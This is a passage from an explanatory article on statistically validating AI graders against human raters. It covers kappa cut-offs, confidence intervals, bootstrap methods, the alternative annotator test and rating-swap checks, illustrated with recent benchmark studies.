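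- The quadratic weighted kappa or the correlation between program and human scores is at least 0.70.
- The program's kappa with a human is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The average scores differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The reason for the 0.70 threshold is that a program whose scores have this correlation with human scores accounts for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). This reasoning applies better to a correlation than to a weighted kappa, and it doesn't explain why half should be enough.

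Casabianca and colleagues prefer to measure how well a program predicts the "true" score, the average that an unlimited number of human raters would give. On their measure, 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than giving every answer the average score. One test item had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in means, but scored only 0.25 on this measure. If both figures described the same large sample, a kappa of 0.86 would imply a score of at least about 0.4, so sampling error or a difference between samples probably explains part of the conflict.

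Google's current advice to developers still uses the 1977 scale. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that experts first label 30 to 50 outputs and calculate the kappa between them. If it is below 0.61, they revise the rubric and try again. They merge their labels by majority vote and test the grader only after kappa reaches that threshold. Checking the experts first makes sense because a rubric that confuses them will probably confuse the grader too. However, the guide justifies 0.61 only as the standard for "substantial" agreement.

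### Why one number can't serve every task

*BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, shows how the choice of rule can decide whether a grader passes. Two reviewers and an AI grader, Sabiá, judged whether answers met particular criteria. The reviewers' kappa with each other was 0.82, while Sabiá's was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other. Both of Sabiá's values count as "substantial", but it would fail the essay-scoring rule because they are 0.13 and 0.18 below the kappa between the reviewers.

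A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for how common each label is. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones. Its kappa with the correct labels is 0.80 if half of the answers are bad and 0.43 if only 5% are. The grader would pass a cut-off of 0.61 in the first case and fail it in the second, even though it is equally good at recognising each kind of answer in both.

Kappa also depends on the number of categories. The two neurologists used four classes. If "certain" and "probable" are merged into one class and "possible" and "doubtful" into another, the same diagnoses of the Winnipeg patients give a kappa of 0.41 instead of 0.21. Quadratic weighted kappa, by contrast, tends to increase with the number of levels, so 0.70 on a three-level scale is a different requirement from 0.70 on a ten-level one.

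Kappa hardly depends on which kind of error a grader makes. Suppose a company checks 1,000 advertising mottos, 100 of them toxic. One grader flags all the toxic mottos and 20 harmless ones. Another flags no harmless mottos but misses 20 toxic ones. Their kappas are 0.90 and 0.88, but the second grader would let 20 toxic mottos reach the public.

The Chrome for Developers guide sets the grader's targets according to how serious each kind of error is. For toxicity, the grader should catch every toxic motto, even if it also flags some harmless ones. For brand fit, missing a bad motto and flagging a good one are equally serious, so the guide recommends the F1 score. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics textbook chapter, says more generally that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings.

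### The experts' own agreement as a yardstick

A relative rule compares the grader with the experts on the same items, which removes much of the effect of label frequencies and the number of categories. The 0.10 limit in essay scoring is one such rule. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* uses another, which accepts a grader whose kappa lies within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. This second rule is lenient because the grader only has to match the pair that agreed least. Adding experts also tends to widen the range, which can make the test easier to pass.

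The kappa between two experts is not a ceiling either. Chrome for Developers tells readers that a grader can't be more aligned than the humans who built it, but a grader can agree with an average of several experts more than they agree with one another. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates how much more. Suppose two raters have a kappa of r with each other, their errors are independent, and a program's scores have the same mean and spread as the raters' average. Then the program's kappa with that average is about

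- r × √(2 / (1 + r)) if the program is as accurate as one rater
- √(2r / (1 + r)) if the program predicts the true scores perfectly

Uto applied this to two collections of essays, ASAP (school essays) and ELLIPSE (essays by English learners), and trained an ordinary scoring program based on the language model BERT on each. The table gives average quadratic weighted kappas:

| | ASAP | ELLIPSE |
|---|---|---|
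| One human rater with the other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Program as accurate as one rater, with the average | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Perfect program, with the average | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| BERT-based program, with the average | 0.752 | 0.538 |

On ELLIPSE, the BERT-based program agrees with human scores more closely than humans agree with each other, but it is less accurate than one rater. A program that fully matched a trained rater would reach only 0.577, so it would fail the fixed requirement of 0.70. These estimates are too high if the raters share a bias.

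The most explicit relative rule in a recent medical study comes from Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their benchmark tests whether models apply medical evidence correctly to individual patients. The grader, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Zhao and colleagues would accept it if either of two conditions held:

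- Its macro-F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the individual physicians' scores.
- The 95% confidence interval of its macro-F1 included the physicians' mean.

Three physicians judged 1,296 criteria in answers to 159 cases. The researchers compared the grader with the majority vote of all three, and each physician with the other two. When those two disagreed on a criterion, a fourth physician decided.

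| | Macro-F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| AI grader | 0.930 | 0.861 |
| Physicians, average of three | 0.904 | 0.810 |

The two comparisons used different reference labels, but each set of labels amounts to a vote of three physicians. If the fourth physician was about as reliable as the others, the comparison is nearly fair, and the grader did at least as well as a typical physician.

The rule is weaker than this result. With three physicians, the lower quartile lies between the lowest score and the middle one, so a grader can pass by doing slightly better than the weakest physician. The confidence interval condition also becomes easier to meet as the sample shrinks, because a wider interval is more likely to include the physicians' mean.

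In the results for single stages of reasoning, the grader's macro-F1 on critical errors was 0.906 (interval 0.825 to 0.970), against 0.930 for the physicians. A grader with a score of 0.87 and an interval of the same width would also have passed. It would be better to choose an acceptable loss in advance and require the whole interval to lie above the physicians' mean minus that loss. Formal tests of replacement build on this idea.

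Another objection to relative rules is that matching experts who barely agree proves little. GPT-4 did as well as a typical expert on the medical summaries described earlier, but the experts' average kappas with one another were only 0.04 to 0.24. If labels are balanced and errors independent, two raters with a kappa of 0.20 are each right about 72% of the time, compared with 90% for raters with a kappa of 0.64. If the experts' kappa is 0.20, a permitted drop of 0.10 lets a grader pass with half that kappa.

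Zhao and colleagues report kappas of only 0.48 to 0.69 for the physicians and 0.70 for the grader on whether an answer applies the evidence correctly. They attribute the result to criteria that are hard to judge and don't treat it as an advantage for the grader.

The objection is a good reason to combine a relative rule with a minimum for the experts' own agreement, such as the 0.61 in Google's guide. If the experts agree less than that, a clearer rubric may help, as it did for the advice to US leaders. If it doesn't, the items may have more than one defensible rating, and agreement with any single label will be weak evidence of the grader's quality.

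Low agreement on single items can still be acceptable when researchers need only averages. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots offer useful help that the user didn't ask for, the grader's weighted kappa with crowd workers was 0.50. The researchers claim only that the grader is good enough to compare pass rates, not that it is interchangeable with humans.

### How precise is a kappa?

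Another sample of items would have given a somewhat different kappa. The approximate standard error, which measures this variation, is

SE(κ) ≈ √(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement, p_e the expected agreement and n the number of items. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa.

Suppose an expert and a grader agree on 85% of 100 items and the agreement expected by chance is 50%, so kappa is 0.70. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) / 0.50 = 0.071, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. On Landis and Koch's scale, that extends from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items, so with 400 items it would run from about 0.63 to 0.77.

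The 30 to 50 outputs in Google's guide are therefore too few to apply its cut-off. If two experts label 40 balanced items and get a kappa of 0.61, the confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.86. Experts could easily reach the cut-off with a poor rubric, or they could miss it with a good one and waste time revising the rubric. A sample this small is still useful for finding unclear criteria, because the experts can discuss each disagreement.

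The number of items needed depends mostly on how far the true kappa is from the cut-off. The table shows how many balanced pass/fail items give an 80% chance that the whole interval will lie above 0.61:

| True kappa | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | about 2,800 |
| 0.70 | about 490 |
| 0.75 | about 175 |
| 0.80 | about 80 |

Few studies plan their samples this way. In the imaging studies that Quinn and colleagues reviewed, the median sample was 47 patients, and no more than 12 of the 79 studies justified the number. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that no method for deciding how many items people should review is widely adopted. It proposes a formula based on a pilot study and warns that an overoptimistic pilot leads to too few reviews. The calculation above has the same weakness, because the researcher must guess the true kappa. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes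 a formal test of replacement, recommends at least 100 items and finds that its statistic needs more items to stabilize when people agree less with one another.

### Bootstrap intervals

The formula for the standard error covers only plain kappa. For alpha, macro-F1 or the difference between two kappas, researchers usually use the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples:

1. From the n items in the study, draw n at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
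2. Calculate the statistic for this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) give an example in which five observers rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also used the bootstrap results to estimate a 95% probability that the true alpha was below a minimum of 0.80, and about a 1% probability that it was below a minimum of 0.70. These estimates are more useful than testing whether agreement is better than chance, which Hayes and Krippendorff consider irrelevant to whether data are reliable enough.

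Their interval is probably too narrow, though, because in each round they drew pairs of judgements rather than whole articles. Several pairs came from the same article, so the method treats related judgements as independent.

They recommend about 10,000 bootstrap repetitions. Chrome for Developers suggests only ten and says that this can mathematically prove a high score isn't luck. Ten repetitions are too few to locate the ends of a 95% interval, and more repetitions can't make up for a small or unrepresentative sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns, based on extensive simulations, against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

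A rule that limits how far the grader's agreement can fall below human agreement needs an interval for that difference. In *BLUEX v2*, simple intervals are about 0.56 to 0.82 for the grader's kappa with the first reviewer and 0.72 to 0.92 for the kappa between reviewers. The true difference could be close to zero or about twice the observed 0.13. Researchers can estimate its interval properly by resampling the items and calculating both kappas on each sample, because the same items affect both.

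Resampling items doesn't show how agreement would change with other experts. If only two physicians took part, a narrow confidence interval describes agreement with those two, and adding items won't show whether other physicians apply the same standard.

### Many ratings from one answer

Rubric-based grading can produce many ratings from few answers. The 200 ratings in *BLUEX v2* come from five models' answers to 11 subquestions, or 55 answers. If the grader misunderstands an answer, it may get several criteria wrong at once, so these ratings contain less information than 200 independent ones.

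The formula for effective votes in the previous section also works here. If N ratings come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same group, the effective number of ratings is N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ). With about 3.6 ratings per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 ratings are equivalent to about 112 independent ratings. Errors may also depend on the question, for example if a criterion is badly worded. With about 18 ratings per subquestion, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 74.

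When ratings of the same answer or question are related, a cluster bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole answers, or whole questions, with all their ratings. Zhao and colleagues resampled their 159 cases this way. Their interval for the grader's macro-F1, 0.915 to 0.945, is about as wide as one for 1,296 independent ratings would be, so the grader's errors were apparently not concentrated in a few cases. But a researcher can't know this in advance, and the cluster bootstrap takes no extra work. Medical studies have the same problem when they include both eyes of one patient. Kowalska and colleagues warn that ignoring the connection between the eyes usually makes intervals too narrow.

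### Rare categories

When one label is rare, precision depends mainly on how many items have that label. In the earlier table where an expert and a grader each pass 94 of 100 answers, kappa is 0.29. The short formula is inaccurate here because it treats expected agreement as known. The full formula gives an interval from about −0.07 to 0.65. Getting an interval as narrow as the one for 100 balanced items would take about 650 such answers. Standard intervals can also include impossible values, such as kappas above 1. Kowalska and colleagues report a kappa of 0.91 for the dogs' right eyes, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.17.

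Recall has the same problem. If a test set includes four toxic mottos and the grader catches them all, its measured recall is 100%. A grader that catches only half of all toxic mottos would also catch all four about 6% of the time.

Researchers can deliberately include more items with the rare label. *Asking Back* (2026), a study of watermarks against the copying of language models, chose items so that half had a "yes" from the grader and half had a "no". For one of the two rubrics, the grader's kappa with the majority of three annotators was 0.84 on 100 items, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.94.

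A kappa computed on a balanced sample describes that sample, not the material the grader will later label. The annotators confirmed 94% of the grader's "yes" labels and 90% of its "no" labels. If the grader said "yes" to only 5% of all items and these rates stayed the same, kappa would be about 0.45. The grader would also miss about two thirds of the items that people would label "yes", because 95% of all items would get a "no" and 10% of those labels would be wrong. Weighting each group by its share of all items corrects the estimate, and researchers should report the weighted figures next to the balanced ones.

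### Designing the check

The experts should rate the items without seeing the grader's labels or each other's, as Zhao and colleagues' physicians did. Chrome for Developers suggests saving time by having a model draft the labels and experts correct them. That may be a good way to collect examples for a prompt, but it inflates agreement, as it probably did when experts reviewed a model's annotations of AI agents' work.

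Hayes and Krippendorff recommend testing agreement on a random sample of the material that the labels will cover. Zhao and colleagues drew three cases at random for each of 53 conditions, but the physicians judged only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers. The grader then scored ten systems and another 852 standardised scenarios on which nobody checked it. It may be equally accurate on the other systems and scenarios, but checking a few answers from each system and each kind of task would have given better evidence.

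After tuning the prompt, researchers need fresh items to measure agreement. Suppose someone tests ten prompts on 100 items each, and all ten have a true kappa of 0.70. If the results varied independently, the best prompt would show a kappa of about 0.81 on average, by luck. The effect is smaller, but still present, when all the prompts are tested on the same items. Arawjo notes that tools for building AI graders rarely separate the items used for tuning from those used for validation.

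Google's guide separates tuning items from test items, but recommends only 15 to 20 fresh items for the test. With 20 balanced items and a kappa of 0.70, the confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 1, so the test would catch only a severe drop in agreement. A researcher with 150 labelled items could instead use 50 for tuning and keep 100 for the final test.

It also helps to settle the main measure, the cut-off and any grounds for excluding ratings before looking at the results. *ProactBench* used a preregistered quality filter, which removed one crowd worker. The paper reports the weighted kappa with that worker (0.48) and without (0.50), so readers can see that the exclusion made little difference.

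Results for each criterion matter because a good average can hide weak agreement on one of them. The grader in the clinical-reasoning study had a kappa of 0.86 overall but 0.70 on applying evidence. But each criterion needs enough items for a useful confidence interval. *ProactBench* had only about four items for each combination of model and situation, too few to calculate a kappa for each model. Quinn and colleagues recommend publishing the full tables of ratings, which let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

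A grader may also label the same item differently on another run. Zhao and colleagues ran their grader at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in a model's answers. Running the grader several times on the validation items shows how much its labels and kappa vary. The repeated labels don't count as additional items, and perfect consistency, which Google's guide requires, doesn't make the labels correct. Researchers who plan to use a majority vote of several runs should validate that vote rather than a single run.

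Researchers need to check the grader again whenever its underlying model changes, because the new version may be stricter or apply the rubric differently. They also need to recheck it when the material changes, for example when a chatbot starts giving much longer answers. If only the model has changed, they can run the new version on the old validation items without paying experts again. But if they then adjust the prompt to improve results on those items, they need new items for the next test.

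## How does the alternative annotator test decide?

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, assesses whether a grader is as good as the people it would replace, which a fixed cut-off for kappa doesn't show. Calderon and colleagues presented it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. It builds on the fair comparison described earlier, in which the researcher holds out one annotator at a time and compares that person and the grader with the remaining annotators. The test adds a statistical rule for deciding whether the grader did well enough.

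### Comparing the grader with one annotator

The researcher first scores the held-out annotator and the grader on every item. For categorical labels, the score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the remaining annotators' ratings, and lower is better.

Suppose the grader and experts 1 and 2 pass an answer that expert 3 fails. If the researcher holds out expert 3, the grader matches both remaining experts and expert 3 matches neither, so the grader does better. If the researcher holds out expert 1, the remaining two experts disagree. The grader and expert 1 each match one of them, so they tie on this item.

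The researcher then counts the items on which each of the two did at least as well as the other. Ties count for both. Here is a possible result for one annotator on 100 items:

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Tie | 65 |
| Annotator better | 20 |
| Grader better | 15 |

The annotator did at least as well on 85% of the items and the grader on 80%, a lead of 5 percentage points for the annotator. Because the grader is much cheaper, it doesn't have to match the annotator. The test only requires evidence that the annotator's true lead is smaller than a margin, ε, that the researcher has chosen.

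For this, the researcher uses a paired t-test. Each item gets a value of 1 if the annotator did better, −1 if the grader did better, and 0 for a tie. In the example, these values have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.592. With a margin of 0.2,

t = (mean − ε) / (standard deviation / √n) = (0.05 − 0.2) / (0.592 / √100) ≈ −2.5

If the annotator's true lead were 0.2, a t this low would occur less than 1% of the time, so the grader wins the comparison. With a margin of 0.1, t is about −0.8. A t that low would occur about 20% of the time if the true lead were 0.1, so the grader doesn't win.

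Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and *AltRA-Test*, a later paper that all three original researchers co-wrote, describes it that way. A win means the grader is probably not worse than the annotator by more than the margin. In the example, the grader wins at the larger margin even though the annotator did better on more items.

### From single comparisons to a verdict

The researcher repeats the comparison for every annotator, which gives the grader several chances to win by luck. The comparisons also depend on one another, because each annotator is part of the reference for all the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%.

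The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With m annotators, the limit for the i-th smallest p-value is

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

For three annotators, the limits are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The researcher finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and the grader wins that comparison and every one before it. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.015 and 0.20, the second is within its limit, so the grader wins two comparisons, even though 0.012 is above the first limit.

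The grader's winning rate is the share of annotators it beats, here two thirds. A grader passes the test if its winning rate is at least 0.5, so with eight annotators it needs to beat only four.

The margin strongly affects how well the grader must do to pass. Suppose the grader gets the same result against each of three annotators, tying on 65 of 100 items. At a margin of 0.2, it can lose to each annotator on seven more items than it wins and still pass. At a margin of 0.1, it must win at least three more items than it loses against each annotator.

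### The average advantage probability

The winning rate is a poor way to rank graders because it changes with the margin, ignores how large the wins are, and can take only four values with three annotators. Calderon and colleagues instead recommend the average advantage probability. For each annotator, the researcher calculates the share of items on which the grader did at least as well as that annotator, then averages the shares. The result estimates how likely the grader is to do at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator on a given item.

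In the worked example, the grader's advantage probability over that annotator is 0.80, and the annotator's corresponding figure is 0.85. The two add up to more than 1 because ties count for both sides, so a value above 0.5 doesn't mean that the grader is better. Reporting both figures, or the share of ties, would prevent that misreading.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that a grader has an advantage probability of 1, the highest possible, if it always gives the annotators' majority label for categorical labels or their mean for numerical ratings.

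When labels are categories, a grader that always gives the majority label does at least as well as any held-out annotator. If the annotator chose the majority label, the two tie. If the annotator chose another label, that label had at most as many votes as the majority label. Holding out the annotator removes one vote from that label and none from the majority label, so the grader matches more of the remaining annotators and does better.

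The proof for ratings uses the fact that the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance from them. Suppose three annotators give an essay 2, 4 and 5, so the mean is 3.67. The annotator who gave a 4 comes closest to doing as well as the mean. The total squared distance from the other two ratings is 4.56 for the mean and 5 for the 4, so the mean is still closer.

The theorem implies that the test rewards agreement with the group, even when the group is wrong. A grader that labeled every item correctly would lose on any item where all the annotators made the same error. Such shared errors are rare if the annotators err independently, but could be common if they trained together or followed the same faulty instruction.

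### How large should the margin be?

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The margin is larger for experts mainly because replacing them saves more money and time, so researchers can accept a larger shortfall from the grader. Calderon and colleagues also advise a smaller margin when annotators agree poorly with one another, since it is harder to justify using a grader that does worse than unreliable annotators.

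The cost argument is incomplete, because tasks that need experts are often the ones where mistakes do the most harm. The rule of thumb gives a grader of medical answers twice the allowance of a grader of restaurant reviews. Calderon and colleagues do list the harm from mistakes among the considerations, and they accept any margin the researcher can justify, but a researcher who simply copies the 0.2 has not weighed that harm. The paper also suggests requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high.

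The recommended values are also based partly on which margins separated the models. When the researchers varied the margin for four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. Margins between these limits make the test informative for those models, but this doesn't show how much loss is acceptable in practice.

### Which models passed in 2025

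The original experiments tested six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B) on ten datasets. These models are all old now, so the results are more useful for understanding the test than for judging current graders. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained instructions but no examples. Two tasks used images, which only four models could process.

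| Task | Annotators | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Framing of climate news | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
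| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

(The paper's text says that almost all models passed on skin lesions, but its results show two of four.)

Graders passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. They did worst on the three expert tasks, with 2 passes out of 18, despite the larger margin.

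MT-Bench comes from the 2023 study behind the well-known 80% agreement figure for GPT-4. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of the comparisons, and pairs of experts agreed on 66%, but GPT-4o beat none of the three experts in the test. This may be due more to a lack of data than to a weak grader. Each expert had labelled only about 82 comparisons, and most comparisons had labels from just two experts, so the reference was usually a single other expert. A failed test means that the researchers couldn't rule out a loss larger than the margin, which doesn't show that the grader was worse.

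On SummEval, the cause was mostly how the models used the scale. The experts gave most summaries a 5 for consistency (whether a summary is faithful to its source), but most of the models gave far fewer 5s. When the researchers added four examples with their majority ratings to the prompt, the models' scores moved closer to the experts'. In repeated draws of 100 items, GPT-4o mini's average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0 to 0.59. Examples helped on most of the five datasets where the researchers tried them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse in 45% of cases.

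Results often differed between criteria within the same task. On skin lesions, all four models passed on the number of colours and a bluish glow but failed on asymmetry and irregular borders. GPT-4o passed the emotional-support task as a whole but only three of its ten criteria: sensitivity, validating the writer's feelings, and pointing to people who could help. No model passed on recognising the writer's mental state. Each criterion had only 88 replies, compared with 880 for the whole task, so the smaller samples may explain some of these failures. Even so, a pass on the whole task would not be a good reason to use GPT-4o to assess mental state.

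### How many items and annotators?

Calderon and colleagues estimated how many items the test needs by repeatedly drawing three annotators and a set number of items from each dataset and testing the best model. At a margin of 0.2, the model usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and in half of the datasets with fewer than 50. At a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items, and on three datasets, including MT-Bench and SummEval, it never passed.

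"The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge" recommends 50 to 100 items and at least three annotators. Below 30 items, the t-test becomes unreliable, so the paper switches to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. The alternative annotator test also runs with two annotators, but each comparison then has only one other person as the reference, so that person's habits can decide the result.

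The number of items needed depends on the margin. In the worked example, if the proportions stayed the same against all three annotators, the grader would need about 60 items to pass at a margin of 0.2 and just over 500 at 0.1.

### Variants for a single expert and for rare labels

Sometimes only one expert is available. A dermatologist might label 100 images and have no time for the rest, so the researcher has to choose between an AI grader and, say, medical students to label them. In this variant of the test, the students label the same 100 images, and the researcher compares how often the grader and each student match the dermatologist. The rest of the test stays the same. A pass supports choosing the grader over the students, but it doesn't show that the grader is as good as the dermatologist, because even a poor grader can pass if the students are careless.

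The same variant works with an answer key, for example to check whether a model beats people on an exam. The researcher then sets the margin to zero, because the test compares performance without weighing cost. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

Rare labels need a different correction. Suppose three experts agree on all of 100 answers, passing 90 and failing ten. A program that passes every answer without reading it ties with each expert on 90 answers and loses on ten, so each expert leads it by 0.1. With a margin of 0.2, t is about −3.3, which is low enough for the program to beat all three experts under the test.

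Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and correct it with inverse probability weighting. Each item's weight is the total number of items divided by the number that share its majority label. In the example, a passing answer gets a weight of 100/90 = 1.11 and a failing one gets 10, so the two labels count equally overall. Each expert's lead rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the program fails the test.

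The weighting lowers precision, because the result now depends mainly on the ten failing answers. By the formula in the paper, the 100 weighted items give only as much precision as 36 equally weighted ones. A researcher who expects a rare label should therefore collect more examples of it.

The problem also appeared in the real data. When rating the consistency of summaries, Mistral 7B gave 97% of the items a score of 5 and was the only model to pass the test, with a winning rate of 1. Its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with the experts' scores. The other models had correlations above 0.5 but beat none of the experts.

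### How much worse can a passing grader be?

A grader can pass while doing worse than the annotators, and the gap in accuracy can be larger than the margin suggests. With a margin of 0.2, a grader can pass even if its accuracy is well over 20 percentage points below the annotators', because ties hide differences in accuracy.

Suppose three annotators on a pass/fail task are each right on 80% of items and make independent errors. The grader and the held-out annotator can get different scores only if they give different labels and the other two annotators agree. Those two are both right on 64% of items, where the correct label scores higher, and both wrong on 4%, where the incorrect label scores higher. The held-out annotator's lead in the test is therefore 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60 times their lead in accuracy. A margin of 0.2 allows the grader to be about 33 percentage points less accurate than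 the annotator (0.2/0.6).

The table gives the accuracy a grader must exceed to pass when the number of items is very large. The kappas are for the case where both labels are equally common.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Kappa between annotators | Accuracy needed, margin 0.2 | Accuracy needed, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 65% | 78% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 47% | 63% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 20% | 45% |

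If annotators are right 80% of the time, a grader that tosses a coin would pass at a margin of 0.2, given enough items. With a small sample, the grader also has to overcome chance variation. On 100 items, it would need to be right about 65% of the time to have an even chance of passing. That is still far below the annotators' 80%, and the required accuracy falls as more items are collected. Anyone who uses the test should therefore also report a direct measure, such as agreement with the majority label, as Calderon and colleagues recommend when annotators are unreliable and there are many categories.

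One objection to the test is that noisy annotators make it too hard to pass. Calderon and colleagues note that inconsistent annotators add variation to every comparison, so a grader needs more items to show that it is good enough. The table shows that this effect is real but modest. With 100 items and a margin of 0.1, the expected t is about −2.6 if the grader and the annotators are all right on 90% of pass/fail items, which is enough for a win. If they are all right on 70%, it is about −2.0, which is borderline.

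But noise helps a poor grader pass, because unreliable annotators can't expose its mistakes. With annotators who are right 70% of the time, a coin toss would pass on roughly half of samples of 100 items at a margin of 0.2, but only rarely at a margin of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise using a margin of 0.1 or less when agreement is low, using more items, and always reporting how well the annotators agree. In the word-relation task, which had 16 categories, pairs of crowd workers agreed only 33% of the time, and GPT-4o passed despite matching the majority label on just 38% of the items.

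*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) used the test to compare GPT-5-mini with three people at labelling patterns found inside language models, with a margin of 0.1. On 58 patterns that raters could call semantic or syntactic, the people's average kappa with one another was only 0.29. GPT-5-mini's average kappa with them was 0.44, and it beat all three, giving it a perfect winning rate. This is good evidence that the model follows the group's shared judgement at least as well as its members do, but because the people agreed so little, it is much weaker evidence that the labels are correct.

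On a second task, with 29 items, GPT-5-mini and all three people gave identical labels. Shafran and colleagues report a winning rate of 1 and call the model statistically indistinguishable from the annotators. But if every item is a tie, the standard deviation is zero and the t-test is undefined. The sample is also below the recommended minimum of 30. A grader that loses to an annotator on 10% of items and ties on the rest would have no losses in 29 items about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), which is above the 2.7% limit for winning all three comparisons. The complete agreement is encouraging, but 29 items are too few to rule out a loss as large as the margin.

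## What if different people rated different items?

The alternative annotator test compares a grader with individual people, so each person has to rate many of the same items. Crowd workers often rate only a few. In one hate-speech collection, 7,912 people each rated about six of the tested posts. Some published datasets also don't record who gave which rating. Of the 20 datasets in *AltRA-Test*, a later paper on the same problem, 11 don't meet the alternative annotator test's requirements.

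### Swapping one rating for the grader's

Even when different people rated different items, a researcher can check how agreement changes when the grader's ratings replace some of the human ones, without needing a consensus label. Suppose three people rated each answer, and their Krippendorff's alpha is 0.60. The researcher replaces one of the three ratings for each answer with the grader's and recalculates alpha. If alpha falls, the grader agrees with the remaining ratings less than the replaced ratings did.

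The fall in alpha understates the difference between the grader and the people. Three raters form three pairs, and the grader belongs to two of them. If the grader uses each label as often as the people do, the new alpha is one third of the old alpha plus two thirds of the grader's alpha with a single person. A grader whose alpha with each person is 0.45 would lower the panel's alpha only from 0.60 to 0.50. In a panel of ten that includes the grader, the grader belongs to a fifth of the pairs and would lower alpha only to 0.57.

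In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the AI grader for their system, which writes surveys of scientific literature, by substituting it for one member of a human panel. The all-human panel had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.658. Replacing one person with the grader gave 0.640, and replacing one person with random ratings gave 0.246. The random ratings show how far kappa would fall if the grader's ratings were uninformative. Kappa stays above zero because the remaining people still agree with one another. In a panel of three, it should fall to about a third of 0.658, or 0.22.

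The grader is clearly much better than random, but Yang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference of 0.018 and don't say how large a loss they would accept. Another sample of surveys might have shown a larger loss or none.

Some researchers add the model to the panel instead of replacing a human rater with it. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review, compares the alpha of the original reviewers' ratings with the alpha after a model's ratings are added. Adding either of the two models lowered alpha. With DeepSeek added, alpha for NeurIPS 2022 was only 0.072. The reviewers agreed poorly even without a model, so a low alpha alone would not have shown that the model had reduced agreement.

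### Replaceable on 91 of 103 criteria

The most extensive use of swapping is in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026), which used 631 answers by economics and medical students in Germany. Two to five trained raters had scored the answers. The researchers had 15 open-weight models score the same answers with many prompts, then replaced each human rater in turn with each combination of model and prompt. They report that on 91 of 103 criteria, a model could replace a person without lowering alpha.

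A criterion counted towards the 91 if at least one swap, with any model, prompt and human rater, left alpha unchanged or higher. The researchers tried 20,464 swaps, about 200 per criterion, and only 14.6% of them avoided a fall in alpha. With that many attempts on 48 to 122 answers per task, some swaps will succeed by luck. Baumartz and colleagues reasonably describe the result as an upper bound on what their configurations can do, but a university can't use it to choose a model and prompt.

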